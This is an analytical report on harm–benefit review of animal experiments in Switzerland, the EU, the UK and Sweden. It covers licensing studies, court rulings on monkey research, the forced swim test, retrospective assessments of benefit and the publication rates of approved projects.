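The same research group also surveyed scientists about their laboratory practice (Reichlin, Vogt and Würbel, 2016, *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*). They invited all 1,891 researchers registered for current animal experiments in Switzerland, and 302 (16%) completed the survey. The table combines the two studies. Its last two columns show the share of researchers who said they normally used each measure and the share who said they had fully reported it in their latest paper.

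| Measure against bias | Did the form ask for it? | Described in applications | Researchers say they use it | Researchers say they reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome chosen in advance | Yes | 18.5% | 90% | 78% |
| Calculation of sample size | Yes | 7.9% | 69% | 18% |
| Statistical analysis plan | Yes | 2.4% | 82% | 71% |
| Concealing which group comes next when assigning animals | No | 17.6% | 52% | – |
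| Random allocation to groups | No | 12.6% | 86% | 44% |
| Rules for including and excluding animals | No | 11.4% | 84% | 45% |
| Blinded assessment of results | No | 3.2% | 47% | 27% |

The survey's questions about concealment were badly worded, which makes the share of respondents who reported concealment less reliable, so the table omits that figure.

### Does approval rest on confidence?

Vogt and colleagues conclude that authorities approve experiments on "implicit confidence rather than explicit evidence of scientific rigor". One objection is that researchers may have used a measure without reporting it on the form. This is a good objection for the four measures that the form did not ask for, since a team could have allocated its animals at random and seen no reason to mention it.

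The form did ask for the other three measures, which were the main outcome, the sample size calculation and a detailed statistical plan. Yet applicants described them in only 9.6% of cases on average, compared with 11.2% for the four it did not ask for. The cantons approved the applications anyway. These three measures are better evidence for the conclusion than the total count, because the authorities accepted forms that lacked information the forms requested.

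The scoring may make the gap look somewhat larger than it was. Vogt and colleagues counted only formal sample size calculations and detailed statistical plans. They separately recorded general remarks about statistics and references to earlier work that supported a sample size. Some applicants who scored zero had therefore written something about sample size or statistics, though not enough for a reader to check the design.

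Confidence could also be justified if a committee knows that a laboratory does careful work, or if a funder has already reviewed the design. Vogt and colleagues reply that some projects, including most from private companies, have no such review. Authorities might also say that their job is to apply the 3Rs and weigh the benefits applicants declare, and that other scientists should judge scientific quality. The weighing would then depend on a benefit that nobody in the licensing process has checked.

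The team compared 50 applications with papers from the same projects to see whether applications predict what researchers later publish. None of the papers described a sample size calculation, and 34% described a statistical plan. The correlation between an application's score and its paper's score was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The ranking of the applications therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranking of the papers (0.34 squared).

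This weak link does not show that better applications led to better experiments, because a scientist who likes to describe methods in detail will do so in both documents, however they run the experiment. In 21 of the 50 pairs, neither document described any of the seven measures.

The survey is better evidence of what happens in the laboratory, and it partly supports the authorities' confidence. If 86% of researchers use random allocation, an application that doesn't mention it usually comes from a team that uses it. But the survey counted people who answered "depends" as users, and the researchers seem to have overrated themselves. 18% said they had fully reported a sample size calculation in their latest paper, but Vogt and colleagues found no such calculation in 50 Swiss papers. The two studies covered different papers, but the gap is a reason to doubt the other survey answers.

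The researchers also knew less about bias than their answers implied. Reichlin and colleagues asked them to choose measures against six kinds of bias, and for most kinds they chose effective measures no more consistently than ineffective ones. More than half had never heard of ARRIVE, the widely endorsed guidelines for reporting animal research. Even by their own account, fewer than half normally used blinded assessment, so a committee that assumed blinding would have been wrong about half the time.

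Switzerland has since revised Form A. The Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences now tell applicants to describe random allocation, blinding, sample size and the statistical plan when they explain why an experiment is suitable. Applicants therefore have less excuse for omitting these details. However, the old form shows that adding a question achieves little if authorities accept applications that do not answer it. Vogt and colleagues' data predate the revision, so they cannot show whether authorities have become stricter.

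### Two monkey experiments in Zürich

In early 2006, two researchers at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to the University of Zürich and the technical university ETH, applied to do two experiments with rhesus macaques.

One was about how the brain learns to see better. Surgeons would fix a head holder to the skulls of four monkeys and implant a chamber to give electrodes access to the brain. After 3 to 12 months of training, each monkey would spend a year doing visual tests in a chair with its head held still, usually for two and a half to three hours at a time. It would pull a lever to show whether one line on a screen lay to the left or right of another, and earn drops of diluted fruit juice for correct answers. On test days it would have no free access to water. The researchers would kill each monkey after one and a half to two years to examine its brain.

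The Bundesgericht's *2C_422/2008* (2009) deals with the other experiment, which was designed to compare the circuits of the neocortex in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 macaques. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain that only mammals have, and the researchers hoped to develop a single theory of how it works. They would do all the operations under anaesthesia and then kill the animals, some after up to 14 days of recovery.

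The committee obtained three expert opinions on each application and recommended refusing both. According to *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), a report in the Zürich newspaper NZZ, the committee found that the aims of this basic research could not justify the experiments, and for the first time it also relied on animal dignity. The cantonal veterinary office overruled the committee and approved both experiments with conditions in October 2006.

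The committee and several of its members appealed to the canton's health department, which cancelled the licence for the learning study in February 2007. It also cancelled the part of the neocortex licence that covered monkeys. The committee had not challenged the use of rats and cats. The researchers appealed to the cantonal administrative court, lost, and appealed again to the Federal Supreme Court. *Tierversuche*, Sprecher's legal article on the rulings, reports that the Federal Supreme Court dismissed both appeals on 7 October 2009.

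Zürich's own animal protection law gave the committee a right to appeal that federal law did not. The federal veterinary office was unlikely to challenge the licences, since it took the researchers' side in court. Without the cantonal rule, both experiments would probably have gone ahead despite the committee's objections, even under the same strict test.

### Why the expected benefit was too small

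The researchers argued that basic research is always important enough to meet the legal test, and that they therefore did not need to show that anybody could use their results. The Bundesgericht disagreed, holding that freedom of research and animal protection have equal rank in the constitution and that an authority must weigh them in each case. If gaining new knowledge always outweighed animal protection, there would be little point in requiring a licence.

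The two experts who supported the learning study thought it would add considerably to knowledge. The researchers also hoped that the results would one day help stroke patients recover, but everyone involved accepted that this was very uncertain. The court therefore rated the benefit as fairly low. It accepted the health department's rating of the strain as degree 3, or possibly 2, because of the restricted water and the long periods with the head fixed.

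The court said that these ratings were not numbers and did not settle the case. It added, against the experiment, that monkeys' suffering has more weight because they are close to humans in their genes and senses, and that the constitution protects the dignity of living things. It also deferred somewhat to the specialist committee. The rulings therefore do not prove that the same benefit would be too small to justify an experiment on mice.

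The strain in the neocortex study was lower, at degree 2, but the benefit was even more distant. The researchers themselves had said that nobody could complete the theory they were aiming for in three years, and reaching it would take countless further animal experiments. The Bundesgericht held that an authority may count as a benefit only the knowledge expected from the experiment in the application. Counting the results of a whole series would mean comparing the benefits of many experiments with the harm of one.

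Suppose that 20 experiments, each causing 80 points of harm, would together produce a theory worth 2,000 points. The series would do 1,600 points of harm, so it would be worth doing. If the authority credited each application with the full 2,000 points, it would approve all 20, but it would also approve a series of 40 that did 3,200 points of harm for the same theory. If it gave no credit until the theory was complete, it would refuse all 20 and lose a worthwhile result. Crediting each of the 20 experiments with an equal share of the theory's value, or 100 points, would avoid both mistakes.

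The court's rule prevents the double counting while still crediting an experiment for anything it would reveal on its own. But it may undervalue basic research whose early steps are useful mainly because of what comes later.

The court also gave more weight to protecting human health than to basic knowledge without any link to health. But according to the 2022 guide for applicants, the legitimate interests are essentially equivalent and reviewers should not set them against each other. The court was applying the older law, so a committee assessing basic research today has some basis for either approach.

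### Later experiments on monkeys

After the rulings, the University of Zürich applied to run experiments on three rhesus macaques. This time a large majority of the committee was in favour, and the veterinary office and the cantonal government also approved the application. Three committee members had appealed, and in January 2016 they took the case to the administrative court, according to Forschung für Leben (2016), a research lobby group that feared all monkey experiments would move abroad.

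The study concerned the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in decisions and working memory. In the decision by the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2015), the cantonal government, the case for approval was that the work would contribute to basic neuroscience and later to treatments for psychiatric disorders. The benefit claimed in 2006 was similar, and its medical use was also some way off. The strain was again degree 3, but supporters said the monkeys would suffer less than in earlier experiments. The same legal test could therefore lead to approval when reviewers judged the strain differently and most of the committee supported the project.

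The animal-law foundation Tier im Recht takes a stricter view of the 2009 rulings. Its article in Welt der Tiere's *Primaten in der Hirnforschung* (2016) argues that only weighty reasons can justify such strain on monkeys, so authorities should set high expectations for the benefit.

### Refusals and conditions

Cantons refuse less than 1% of the experiments requested, according to the same foundation's *New TIR brochure* (2021). The foundation, Tier im Recht, campaigns for tighter limits on animal research and gives no count to support the figure. The FSVO publishes the official record of refusals in its annual statistics, according to its *Questions and answers on animal experiments*. Vogt and colleagues started with 1,590 new research applications from three years, or 530 a year. If the foundation is right, cantons would refuse at most about five of those a year.

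Tier im Recht blames the low rejection rate on blind trust in the benefits of animal research. The rate may also be low partly because animal welfare officers check applications, committees ask questions about them, and researchers are told to apply only if the balance is favourable. But the FSVO also says that authorities reject applications that are incomplete or cannot be adequately verified. If the authorities had applied this rule strictly to the three measures against bias on the old form, they would have had to send back or refuse most of the applications that Vogt and colleagues read.

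The foundation also points out that 19,712 animals were used in experiments of the highest severity in 2020, up 68% from 11,699 in 2012. This rise does not show that committees became more lenient, because researchers have tended to put the same harm in a higher category since the FSVO revised its guidance on severity in 2018. The FSVO also suggests that research priorities may have changed, with particularly strong growth in cancer research.

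The number of conditional approvals would also be a poor measure of strictness. In 2006 the veterinary office approved both monkey experiments with conditions, so both would have added to that number, but the courts later decided that neither experiment should have used monkeys.

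## Approval and refusal in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union also makes harm–benefit analysis a legal condition of animal experiments, and Britain has kept that condition since leaving the EU. Refusals under these rules are very rare. From the start of 2021 to the end of April 2026, Britain refused one application for a research project. Official figures contain much less information about how many projects reviewers improved, or how many researchers gave up before a decision.

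### What the Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) forbids any project on animals until an authority in the member state has evaluated and approved it. For the mouse study of a stroke drug, the authority would have to evaluate the aim and predicted benefit, and check that the plan complies with the 3Rs. It would put each procedure in one of four severity classes: non-recovery (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic), mild, moderate or severe. It would then carry out a harm–benefit analysis.

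The authority must also decide whether to carry out a retrospective assessment of whether the project achieved its aims and how much harm it did. This is compulsory for severe procedures and for all work on primates. If the authority classed the stroke surgery as severe, it would have to assess the project again after the work ended.

The Directive helps reviewers assess harm through an annex on severity, but it has no guidance on assessing benefits, as *Reviewing the Review* (Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues, 2021) points out. US rules also lack such guidance. The Directive does require authorities to consider expertise in experimental design and, where appropriate, in statistics.

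It also sets an upper limit on suffering, regardless of the benefit. Without an exemption, a member state may not approve a project that involves severe pain or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be relieved. No state had asked for an exemption by 2021. Jörgensen and colleagues found no definition of "long-lasting", and no Swedish committee had ever judged that a project exceeded the limit. A European Commission document suggests that even several weeks of severe arthritis in mice could get approval.

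The authority has 40 working days to decide from the day it receives a complete and correct application, and can take 15 more if the project is complex. Approval lasts at most five years, and any change that could harm the animals' welfare needs a new evaluation. Member states must also submit an anonymous summary of each authorised project, including its predicted harms and benefits, for publication. The rule does not cover refused projects, so outsiders have no matching record of what authorities turned down.

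### Local review and Home Office inspectors

The Home Office, the interior ministry, licenses animal research in England, Scotland and Wales under the 1986 Act, through its Animals in Science Regulation Unit. The researcher, the project and the place each need a licence. At the end of 2024 there were licences for 13,311 people, 2,315 projects and 134 establishments.

A project application goes first to the establishment's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, whose members include the attending vet and a senior animal technologist. According to Hawkins, this body applies local values and advises the establishment's licence holder whether to support the project. If the licence holder signs the application, a Home Office inspector carries out the harm–benefit analysis. The Home Office also consults the Animals in Science Committee, an independent body that advises ministers, on the most sensitive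 proposals, such as those for severe procedures on dogs.

This arrangement gives the project one set of reviewers who know the laboratory and another who do not work for it. Until July 2021, each establishment had an assigned inspector. Ending that practice made inspectors more distant from the people they regulate, but may also have deprived them of the kind of local knowledge that the second committees lacked in the 2001 US study.

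The inspectors have little time for each application. At the end of 2024 the unit had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors, and that year it granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments. New applications went through an average of 2.4 versions before approval, according to the Home Office's *Animal Experiments* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, which makes about 1,130 versions in total. With the amendments, each inspector would have had to read about 250 documents in the year, or more than one per working day. Many amendments are probably minor, but applications for five-year programmes can be long.

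### Applications refused, dropped and returned

The table shows British figures alongside those from a Swedish sample. The earliest row comes from a freedom-of-information reply in which the Home Office gave the outcomes of three years of applications. Another 38 applications from those years were still waiting for a decision.

| Place and period | Applications | Approved | Refused | Dropped by the applicant |
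|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2004–2006 | 1,709 | 1,593 | 0 | 78 |
| Britain, 2021–2024 | – | 1,425 (without 2022) | 1 | Not counted |
| Britain, January 2025 to April 2026 | – | – | 0 | Not counted |
| Sweden, two months of 2017 | 78 | 77 | 1 not approved | Outside the sample |

The figures for recent refusals come from two more Home Office parliamentary answers, both titled *Animal Experiments* (2025 and 2026). The approvals figure is the sum of the 493 licences that the Home Office (2022) reported for 2021 and the regulator's counts of 460 for 2023 and 472 for 2024.

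The only project that failed was for training and education. The Home Office refused it in November 2024 under the necessity test, because a scientifically satisfactory alternative existed. Reviewers can judge such a case fairly easily, since they know in advance what the students must learn and can assess whether a model or a video would teach it. Necessity is harder to judge for research projects, because applicants can always claim that their question is new.

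The Home Office argues that the number of refusals does not show how strict the system is, because applicants can amend or withdraw a weak proposal first. The older figures support this. In 2004–2006 applicants dropped 4.6% of their projects, while the Home Office refused none. Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, gives 115 dropped applications and one refusal for a period of about two years up to December 2002. Ministers explained that inspectors usually identified hopeless proposals in early discussions, before a formal refusal was needed.

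The Home Office rejects refusals as a measure of review, but it does not keep the figures that could replace them. It no longer counts dropped applications and says only that they are rare. If the share were the same as in 2004–2006, more than 20 projects a year would still be dropped. Some might have failed the necessity test, while others might have lost their funding or their lead scientist. In May 2026 the Home Office said it also does not centrally record how often applicants change a project because of a non-animal alternative.

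The best remaining evidence is the number of versions each application went through before approval. The Home Office reported an average of 2.55 over four years. That average is possible if the regulator returned nearly all applications once or twice, or if it approved half at the first attempt and returned the other half about three times each. A member of Parliament had asked what proportion went back because of errors and what proportion because essential information was missing, but the answer contained only the average. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the work done during review changes experiments, though it is good evidence that review involves work.

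With one failure in 78 Swedish applications, the true share of failures could plausibly be anything up to about 7%. The sample included only applications with a decision on file, so it left out any that researchers had withdrawn.

### What Swedish applications left out

In Sweden, applications and decisions are public documents, so outsiders can see more than the totals. Six regional committees, each chaired by a lawyer, decide on the country's projects. Jörgensen and colleagues drew three cases at random from each committee and compared all 18 with the legal requirements. A second scientist rescored the most important items without seeing the first scores. The table gives the results for the applications.

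| Required or requested information | Adequate | Incomplete | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff will recognise pain and distress | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Why and how closely staff must monitor the animals | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Signs that an animal has reached the point where staff must end its suffering | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Harm, in the applicant's own weighing | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Benefit, in the applicant's own weighing | 9 | 6 | 3 |
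| Replacement | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Reduction | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Refinement | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Committees approved applications despite these gaps, and their written decisions did little to fill them. All 18 decisions gave a severity class, but none mentioned replacement, reduction or refinement. Four described the harm and the benefit, ten had only a stock sentence saying that the project's importance outweighed the animals' suffering, and four mentioned neither harm nor benefit. Some applicants had confused reduction with refinement, and the committees did not correct them in any of the decisions.

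The application form explains some of the omissions. It did not ask how staff would recognise pain, what signs would lead them to end an animal's suffering or why the animals needed monitoring, although Swedish rules required all three. It asked about the 3Rs only in the public summary, where a scientist might reasonably leave out technical detail. But the form did ask applicants to weigh harm against benefit, and fewer than half dealt adequately with the harm. In Switzerland, too, applicants left out information that their form requested, and the authorities approved their experiments.

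The committees can be partly defended, because a written decision does not record what members said, and Swedish law in 2017 strictly required reasons only for decisions that went against someone's interests. An approval does not go against the applicant's interests. In eight of the 18 cases, the small group that prepared the case for the full committee had written adequate reasons. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate how often Swedish review falls short, or to rank the committees.

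One committee, however, gave adequate reasons in all three of its decisions. It used the same form and worked under the same law as the other five, so neither the form nor the law can fully explain why the others did not do the same.

A larger study by Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025), *Approved Ambiguities*, examined 44 applications from 2020 and again found that information on harm, benefit and the 3Rs was often insufficient or missing. The Swedish Board of Agriculture, which wrote the form, told the researchers that each committee decides what information it needs and that applicants may leave out irrelevant points. This is sensible when, for example, no animal will feel pain, but it means that nobody can tell from the file whether the applicant judged a missing point irrelevant or forgot it.

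### The British review of harm–benefit analysis

The Animals in Science Committee's *Review of harm-benefit analysis in the use of animals in research* (2017), by a group led by Professor Gail Davies, examined how Britain weighs harm against benefit. Its foreword shows why benefit is hard to judge. In England and Wales, a woman's life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years in 1871 to 83 in 2011, and medical progress was one of many causes. An inspector who accepts that animal research contributed to this rise still has no way to work out what one new application will add.

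The review made 27 recommendations. In May 2018 the committee's chair, Landers (2018), wrote to the minister to set out those meant for the regulator. In December 2020 the Animals in Science Committee issued a separate summary for local review bodies, with advice on assessing and monitoring harms, assessing benefits, and weighing the two. It therefore expected local bodies to help with the weighing rather than leave it all to inspectors.

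It is hard to tell whether inspectors now weigh benefits differently, because the Home Office keeps no central record of why applications change. The government's response to the committee's later work on a single method is much easier to follow, because a minister answered the recommendations one by one.

### The forced swim test

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse in a cylinder of water where it cannot touch the bottom or escape, usually for six minutes. The researcher then dries and warms the mouse and returns it to its cage, according to the Science Media Centre. Some scientists have treated it as a sign of despair when the mouse stops struggling and floats, and so used the test as a model of depression. Others use it to screen antidepressants or study how the brain responds to stress.

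For years inspectors judged the forced swim test one project at a time. When the Animals in Science Committee reported on it in 2023, 18 project licences allowed it. According to PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, the committee advised the government to stop the test being used as a model of human depression or to study anxiety and its treatment. But the University of Bristol, defending its own research in *Forced swim test case study*, emphasises that the committee found the test justified for studying the neurobiology of stress.

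The government accepted the advice, and its reply, *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom*, committed the regulator to require a specific justification for the test in each application and to review existing licences. Since March 2024 the Home Office has granted no licences for the test as a model of depression. Nine licences still allowed the test on 1 March 2024, and the number later fell to four and then to three. The number had already halved between the committee's report and 1 March 2024, so the new policy cannot account for the whole fall. Some licences may have expired.

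In November 2025 the government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, which lists the forced swim test among methods whose alternatives need more development. The Humane Research Trust, a charity that funds research without animals, summarises the government's commitment as no new licences of any kind. In 2026, therefore, the test is legal in Britain only under the remaining licences, which are due to expire by 2028.

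Committee review of a method differs from ordinary licensing partly in who has the expertise. An inspector with a few hours for an application must rely heavily on the applicant, who has probably used the test for years, and the next inspector has to start again with the next applicant. A committee can study the evidence on a method once, hear from its users and critics, and apply its conclusion to every laboratory.

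The disadvantage is that a mistake also affects every laboratory. Suppose 18 laboratories want to use a test that does not measure what they claim, and an inspector has a 20% chance of noticing the problem in each application. On average, about 14 of the 18 will get approval. A specialist committee with an 80% chance of noticing would usually stop all 18, but one time in five it would approve the test for all of them, and inspectors might then stop asking about it. A committee that wrongly condemned a sound test would block it for every laboratory. The British committee lowered this risk by judging each purpose separately.

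The decision also shows that a method can be rejected even when it has no replacement. The test was ruled out for depression research because it is a poor guide to the human illness. In February 2024 the Home Office was still asking the science ministry and the national research funder to consider research into non-animal alternatives, according to its *Animal Experiments*. An inspector who asked only whether an alternative existed would have had to approve the test.

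So far this approach has affected few animals. Researchers carried out 250 forced swim procedures in 2024, about one in 10,000 of all procedures on animals in Britain that year. The 2025 strategy extends the approach to some more common tests, including one that uses rabbits to detect fever-causing contamination, which was due to stop by the end of 2025. According to the Home Office's *Animal Experiments*, inspectors will keep judging applications for one group of tests in the strategy in the usual way until each test's deadline. A committee could not study every method like this, and most research projects combine several.

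### Delay and near-automatic approval

Researchers complain that review is slow and expensive, as the article in The Scientist did about US committees. The British regulator allows itself 40 working days for a new application and another 40 each time the applicant resubmits it. Applications go through an average of 2.4 versions, so the regulator could take 96 working days, or about 19 weeks, and a complex project could take 26 weeks. These are upper limits, and many decisions are probably faster, but the limits exclude local review and the time the applicant spends rewriting.

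Applicants must also have funding before they apply, so a laboratory may be paying staff from a three-year grant while it waits. A 19-week wait takes up 12% of the grant period. Fear of delay can also harm animals, if a team avoids asking for a gentler procedure because amending its licence might hold up the work.

Critics complain that approval is almost automatic. In a February 2026 debate, the minister replied that funders and local review bodies examine a project before it reaches the regulator (Hansard, *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, 2026). This explains the low refusal rate only if each check is independent. Jörgensen and colleagues describe research on committees, much of it Canadian, in which members trusted that the funder had judged the science and that the researcher had applied the 3Rs. If inspectors trust the local body in the same way, a project could pass every check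 without anyone having tested the claim that it would be useful.

Members of Parliament have also criticised the trend in animal use. Hansard's *Animal Testing* records one of them pointing out in July 2026 that procedures had fallen by only 4% in 2025, to 2.45 million, while procedures on dogs had risen by 9% and on monkeys by 13%. These figures are weak evidence about review, because they also depend on how much companies and funders spend on research.

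The two complaints can both be true, because a slow review may still leave an experiment unchanged. British applications have gone through a single electronic system since 2019, so the Home Office should be able to compare the first and last versions of a sample of applications and publish how often the aim, the method or the number of animals changed.

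## What approved animal experiments delivered

A committee approves an experiment partly because it expects a benefit, but few researchers have checked whether the benefit occurred. Some have compared old animal studies with later medical practice, and others have counted how many approved projects led to a publication. In the UK and the EU, some projects must also end with an official assessment of what they achieved.

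### Six treatments and 212 animal studies

In *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions*, Pound and Nicol made what they believe was the first systematic attempt to weigh the actual harms and benefits of a range of animal studies. They started from a 2007 review by Perel and colleagues, who had chosen six treatments with a clear effect on patients, good or bad, and searched for every controlled animal study of those treatments. Pound and Nicol could use 212 of the 228 studies Perel and colleagues found. These dated from 1967 to 2005 and involved about 27,000 animals, mostly sheep, rabbits and rodents, but also some baboons and monkeys.

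Pound and Nicol then placed the studies of each treatment on Bateson's cube, which has axes for suffering, likelihood of benefit and importance. Six animal welfare specialists at the University of Bristol rated the suffering caused by the typical procedures as mild, moderate or severe. Pound and Nicol judged likelihood of benefit by checking whether the results in animals agreed with those in people, and whether doctors now use the treatment. They judged importance by combining the quality of the research with its average number of citations. Perel and colleagues had looked for random allocation, concealment and blinding, and rated the quality as poor for all six treatments.

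| Treatment | Studies | Suffering | Benefit | Importance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drugs for stroke | 97 | High | Medium to high | Medium | Not permissible |
| Corticosteroids before premature birth, to help the baby breathe | 56 | Medium or high | High | Low | Not permissible |
| Tirilazad for stroke | 18 | High | None | Low | Not permissible |
| Corticosteroids for brain injury | 17 | High | None | Low | Not permissible |
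| Bisphosphonates for osteoporosis | 16 | Medium or high | High | Medium | Permissible if suffering was medium |
| Antifibrinolytics to reduce bleeding | 8 | Mild to severe | Animal results inconclusive | – | No verdict |

Only the bisphosphonate studies with moderate suffering passed, and they made up less than 7% of the 212.

The ratings for suffering may be somewhat too high. Of the 212 papers, 206 did not mention painkillers, and the specialists said they had to rate as severe some procedures that pain relief might have made milder. Pound and Nicol reply that, according to earlier research, scientists who did not report pain relief usually gave none.

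### How the clot-dissolving drugs got their verdict

The largest group of studies tested tPA, the one stroke treatment that had worked in people out of more than 1,000 in the 2006 count. Pound and Nicol reached their verdict on it as follows:

1. They rated suffering as high. Researchers blocked an artery to the brain, in 11 studies while the animal was awake, and the animals often could not stand afterwards. In 37 of the 97 studies, some animals died before the planned end.
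2. They rated benefit as medium to high. The drug reduced brain damage in animals and reduced death and disability in patients, despite a risk of bleeding in both. Doctors use it, but only within about 4.5 hours of a stroke, and some dispute its value.
3. They rated importance as medium. The quality was poor, but the studies had 5,370 citations, or 55 each, compared with an average of 50 for the whole sample.
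4. High suffering put the studies in the part of the cube where research is unacceptable.

The tPA studies would have failed even if Pound and Nicol had rated their benefit as high, because they would then have had the same scores as the bisphosphonate studies that caused severe suffering, which also failed. With high benefit and medium suffering, they would have had the same scores as the bisphosphonate studies that passed. On this reading of the cube, no experiment that causes severe suffering can pass, however large its benefit, so the mouse study of a stroke drug would probably fail before anyone knew whether the drug worked. The 7% figure depends on this rule against severe suffering, which is not in EU law.

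The share of research judged permissible also depends on citations. Because the quality was poor throughout, only an above-average number of citations could raise a treatment's importance to medium. The 56 studies of corticosteroids before premature birth, which make up 26% of the sample, had 44 citations each. About eight more per study would have put them above the average, and those with moderate suffering would then have matched the bisphosphonate studies that passed. The permissible share could have risen to as much as a third. If citations had not been counted, it would probably have been zero.

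### The hindsight objection

Tirilazad helped animals but increased death and disability in patients. The first animal studies in the sample appeared in 1990 and the first trials in people in 1994, so a committee reviewing the early animal studies could not have known that the drug would harm patients. Its approval might have been reasonable at the time, even if the experiments look unjustified now that the drug has failed.

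This objection is weaker against Pound and Nicol's verdicts than it may seem. Even if every treatment received the highest possible score for benefit, as if all the hopes at approval had come true, tirilazad and corticosteroids for brain injury would still fail because suffering was high and importance low. None of the other refusals would become an approval either. The citation scores rely on hindsight, but a committee can examine suffering and measures against bias in advance.

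The objection is stronger against Pound and Nicol's wider conclusion that regulation failed to ensure that only beneficial research went ahead. No committee could ensure that before seeing the results. Pound and Nicol also say their study was not an audit of prospective review. The law did not require a harm–benefit analysis for most of the experiments, so their findings cannot show how well committees carry one out.

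The best reply to the objection is that people could often have seen at the time that the evidence was weak. *Can prospective systematic reviews of animal studies improve clinical translation?* describes several treatments that failed in patients, including laser therapy for wounds and a booster vaccine against tuberculosis. Reviewers who later examined the animal studies concluded that the studies had never given good grounds for a clinical trial. But the reviewers already knew that the trials had failed, which may have made them stricter. Their finding also concerns the decision to test a treatment on people, and a committee deciding on an early animal experiment has less evidence.

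Past results can still improve predictions. Pound and Nicol want reviewers to presume that a study is unlikely to bring clinical benefit unless the applicant makes a strong case, based on a systematic review of earlier animal studies and related research on patients. *Animal to human translation* describes an analysis of 101 articles that promised a new treatment or means of prevention on the basis of animal data. Only 16 of the ideas reached clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. A committee that hears a similar promise could start from a chance of about 12% that the idea will reach a clinical trial and have a positive result. The same review describes a follow-up of 51 applications to animal ethics committees, which found very little clinical use within ten years, though ten years may be too short.

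### The value of a negative result

Perel and colleagues chose only treatments with a known effect on people, so Pound and Nicol's sample could not include a treatment that scientists dropped because it failed in animals. The sample therefore misses one of the main benefits of animal research, which is sparing patients a futile trial. It also leaves out treatments that did nothing for patients, such as nimodipine, so the selection does not favour only one side.

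Neither tirilazad nor corticosteroids for brain injury can claim this kind of benefit, because the animal results were positive and the treatments harmed patients.

Agreement between animal and human results is not in itself a benefit. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* compares results for 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each. Results were positive in 79% of the animal studies and 50% of the randomised trials in people, and the two often agreed. Yet regulators approved only 5% of the therapies tested on animals. Many things can stop a promising treatment after the animal work.

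### From approval to publication

Publication is easier to check than clinical benefit, because a scientist can publish within a few years but clinical benefit can take decades. Two teams took approved protocols and searched for the papers that resulted from them.

van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rate in preclinical research*, followed projects that the University Medical Center Utrecht had approved in 2008 and 2009 for three departments, mainly for heart research. Researchers gave access to 95 of 104 applications. After excluding training projects and 20 projects that never took place, the team had 67 to follow. Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019), in *Publication rates in animal research*, drew a random sample of 210 protocols at two German university medical centres and could be certain that researchers had completed 158 of them.

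| | Utrecht | Two German centres |
|---|---|---|
| Projects followed | 67 | 158 |
| At least one full paper | 46% | 58% |
| At least one publication of any kind | 60%, with conference abstracts | 67%, with doctoral theses |
| Share of animals in the publications | 26% | Not counted |

Both teams counted a project as published if a single paper reported part of it, which overstates how much of the work was reported. At Utrecht, researchers used 5,590 animals and reported 1,471. Of the 4,119 unreported animals, 2,931 (71%) were used in projects that had published something, and 1,188 in projects that had published nothing. A committee that asked only whether the last project had led to a paper would overlook most of the unreported animals.

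Researchers reported 23% of the small animals (mice, rats and rabbits), compared with 52% of the large ones (pigs, dogs and sheep). Laboratories often combine several projects in one paper, which makes animals hard to trace. Van der Naald and colleagues accept that some of the animals they counted may have come from other projects, so the true overall share may be lower than 26%. No one seems to have made a similar count elsewhere, so the figure may not hold for other fields. The share of projects published is better supported, because the two teams working independently got fairly similar results.

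Waiting longer would probably not have turned up more publications. At Utrecht the first publication appeared on average 31 months after approval, and a second search in 2019 found no more. In a survey, the researchers most often said they had not published because the result was not statistically significant, the study was a pilot, or there had been technical problems with the animal model.

The same delay makes it hard to tell whether 11 of the animal studies Pound and Nicol counted were needless repetition. Each came out after a review of clinical trials had settled the treatment's effect on patients, but within three years of that review, so committees may have approved many of them before the answer was known.

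### Why unpublished work loses its justification

A committee accepts harm to animals in exchange for knowledge that other people can use. Wieschowski and colleagues argue that this justification becomes highly questionable if the results are never published. Only the laboratory that did the work can then learn from it, although the animals suffered just as much.

The publication rate can decide whether an experiment is justified, as the invented numbers for the mouse study of a stroke drug show. The harm was 80 points, and a correct answer was worth 1,000 points if somebody acted on it. If the study has a 50% chance of being valid, and people act on one in three published results and no unpublished ones, the expected benefit is 167 points when publication is certain. At the German rate of 58% for full papers, the benefit falls to 97 points, which still exceeds the harm. At the Utrecht rate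 of 46%, it falls to 77, and the experiment is no longer justified.

Unpublished work also weakens the review of later proposals. A committee cannot refuse an experiment as unnecessary if another laboratory has the answer but hasn't published it, so more animals may suffer for the same result.

Some unpublished experiments are still useful. For example, a pilot may show that an operation does not work, which saves the laboratory from using more animals on it. But this benefit is usually much smaller than the one described in the application.

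Publication, unlike most of the expected benefit, is largely under the applicant's control, so a committee could ask applicants to commit to it. Van der Naald and colleagues helped set up a public register, preclinicaltrials.eu, where researchers can describe an animal study before they start. Utrecht University and its medical centre decided to make registration compulsory. A register lets other scientists and committees know that a study exists and ask what happened to it, though it cannot force anyone to publish.

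### What retrospective assessments contain

The UK requires retrospective assessments of projects that involve severe procedures, primates, dogs, cats, horses or endangered species, and of projects for education and training. Under the guidance for Northern Ireland, the Department of Health's *Retrospective Assessment* (2026), the licence holder collects information on the project's aims, harms, benefits and lessons for the 3Rs. The local ethical review body considers this information, and the licence holder then writes a summary. An inspector reports on whether the summary is fair and whether the harms and benefits match those in the original application. The Home Office publishes both documents alongside the project's original public summary.

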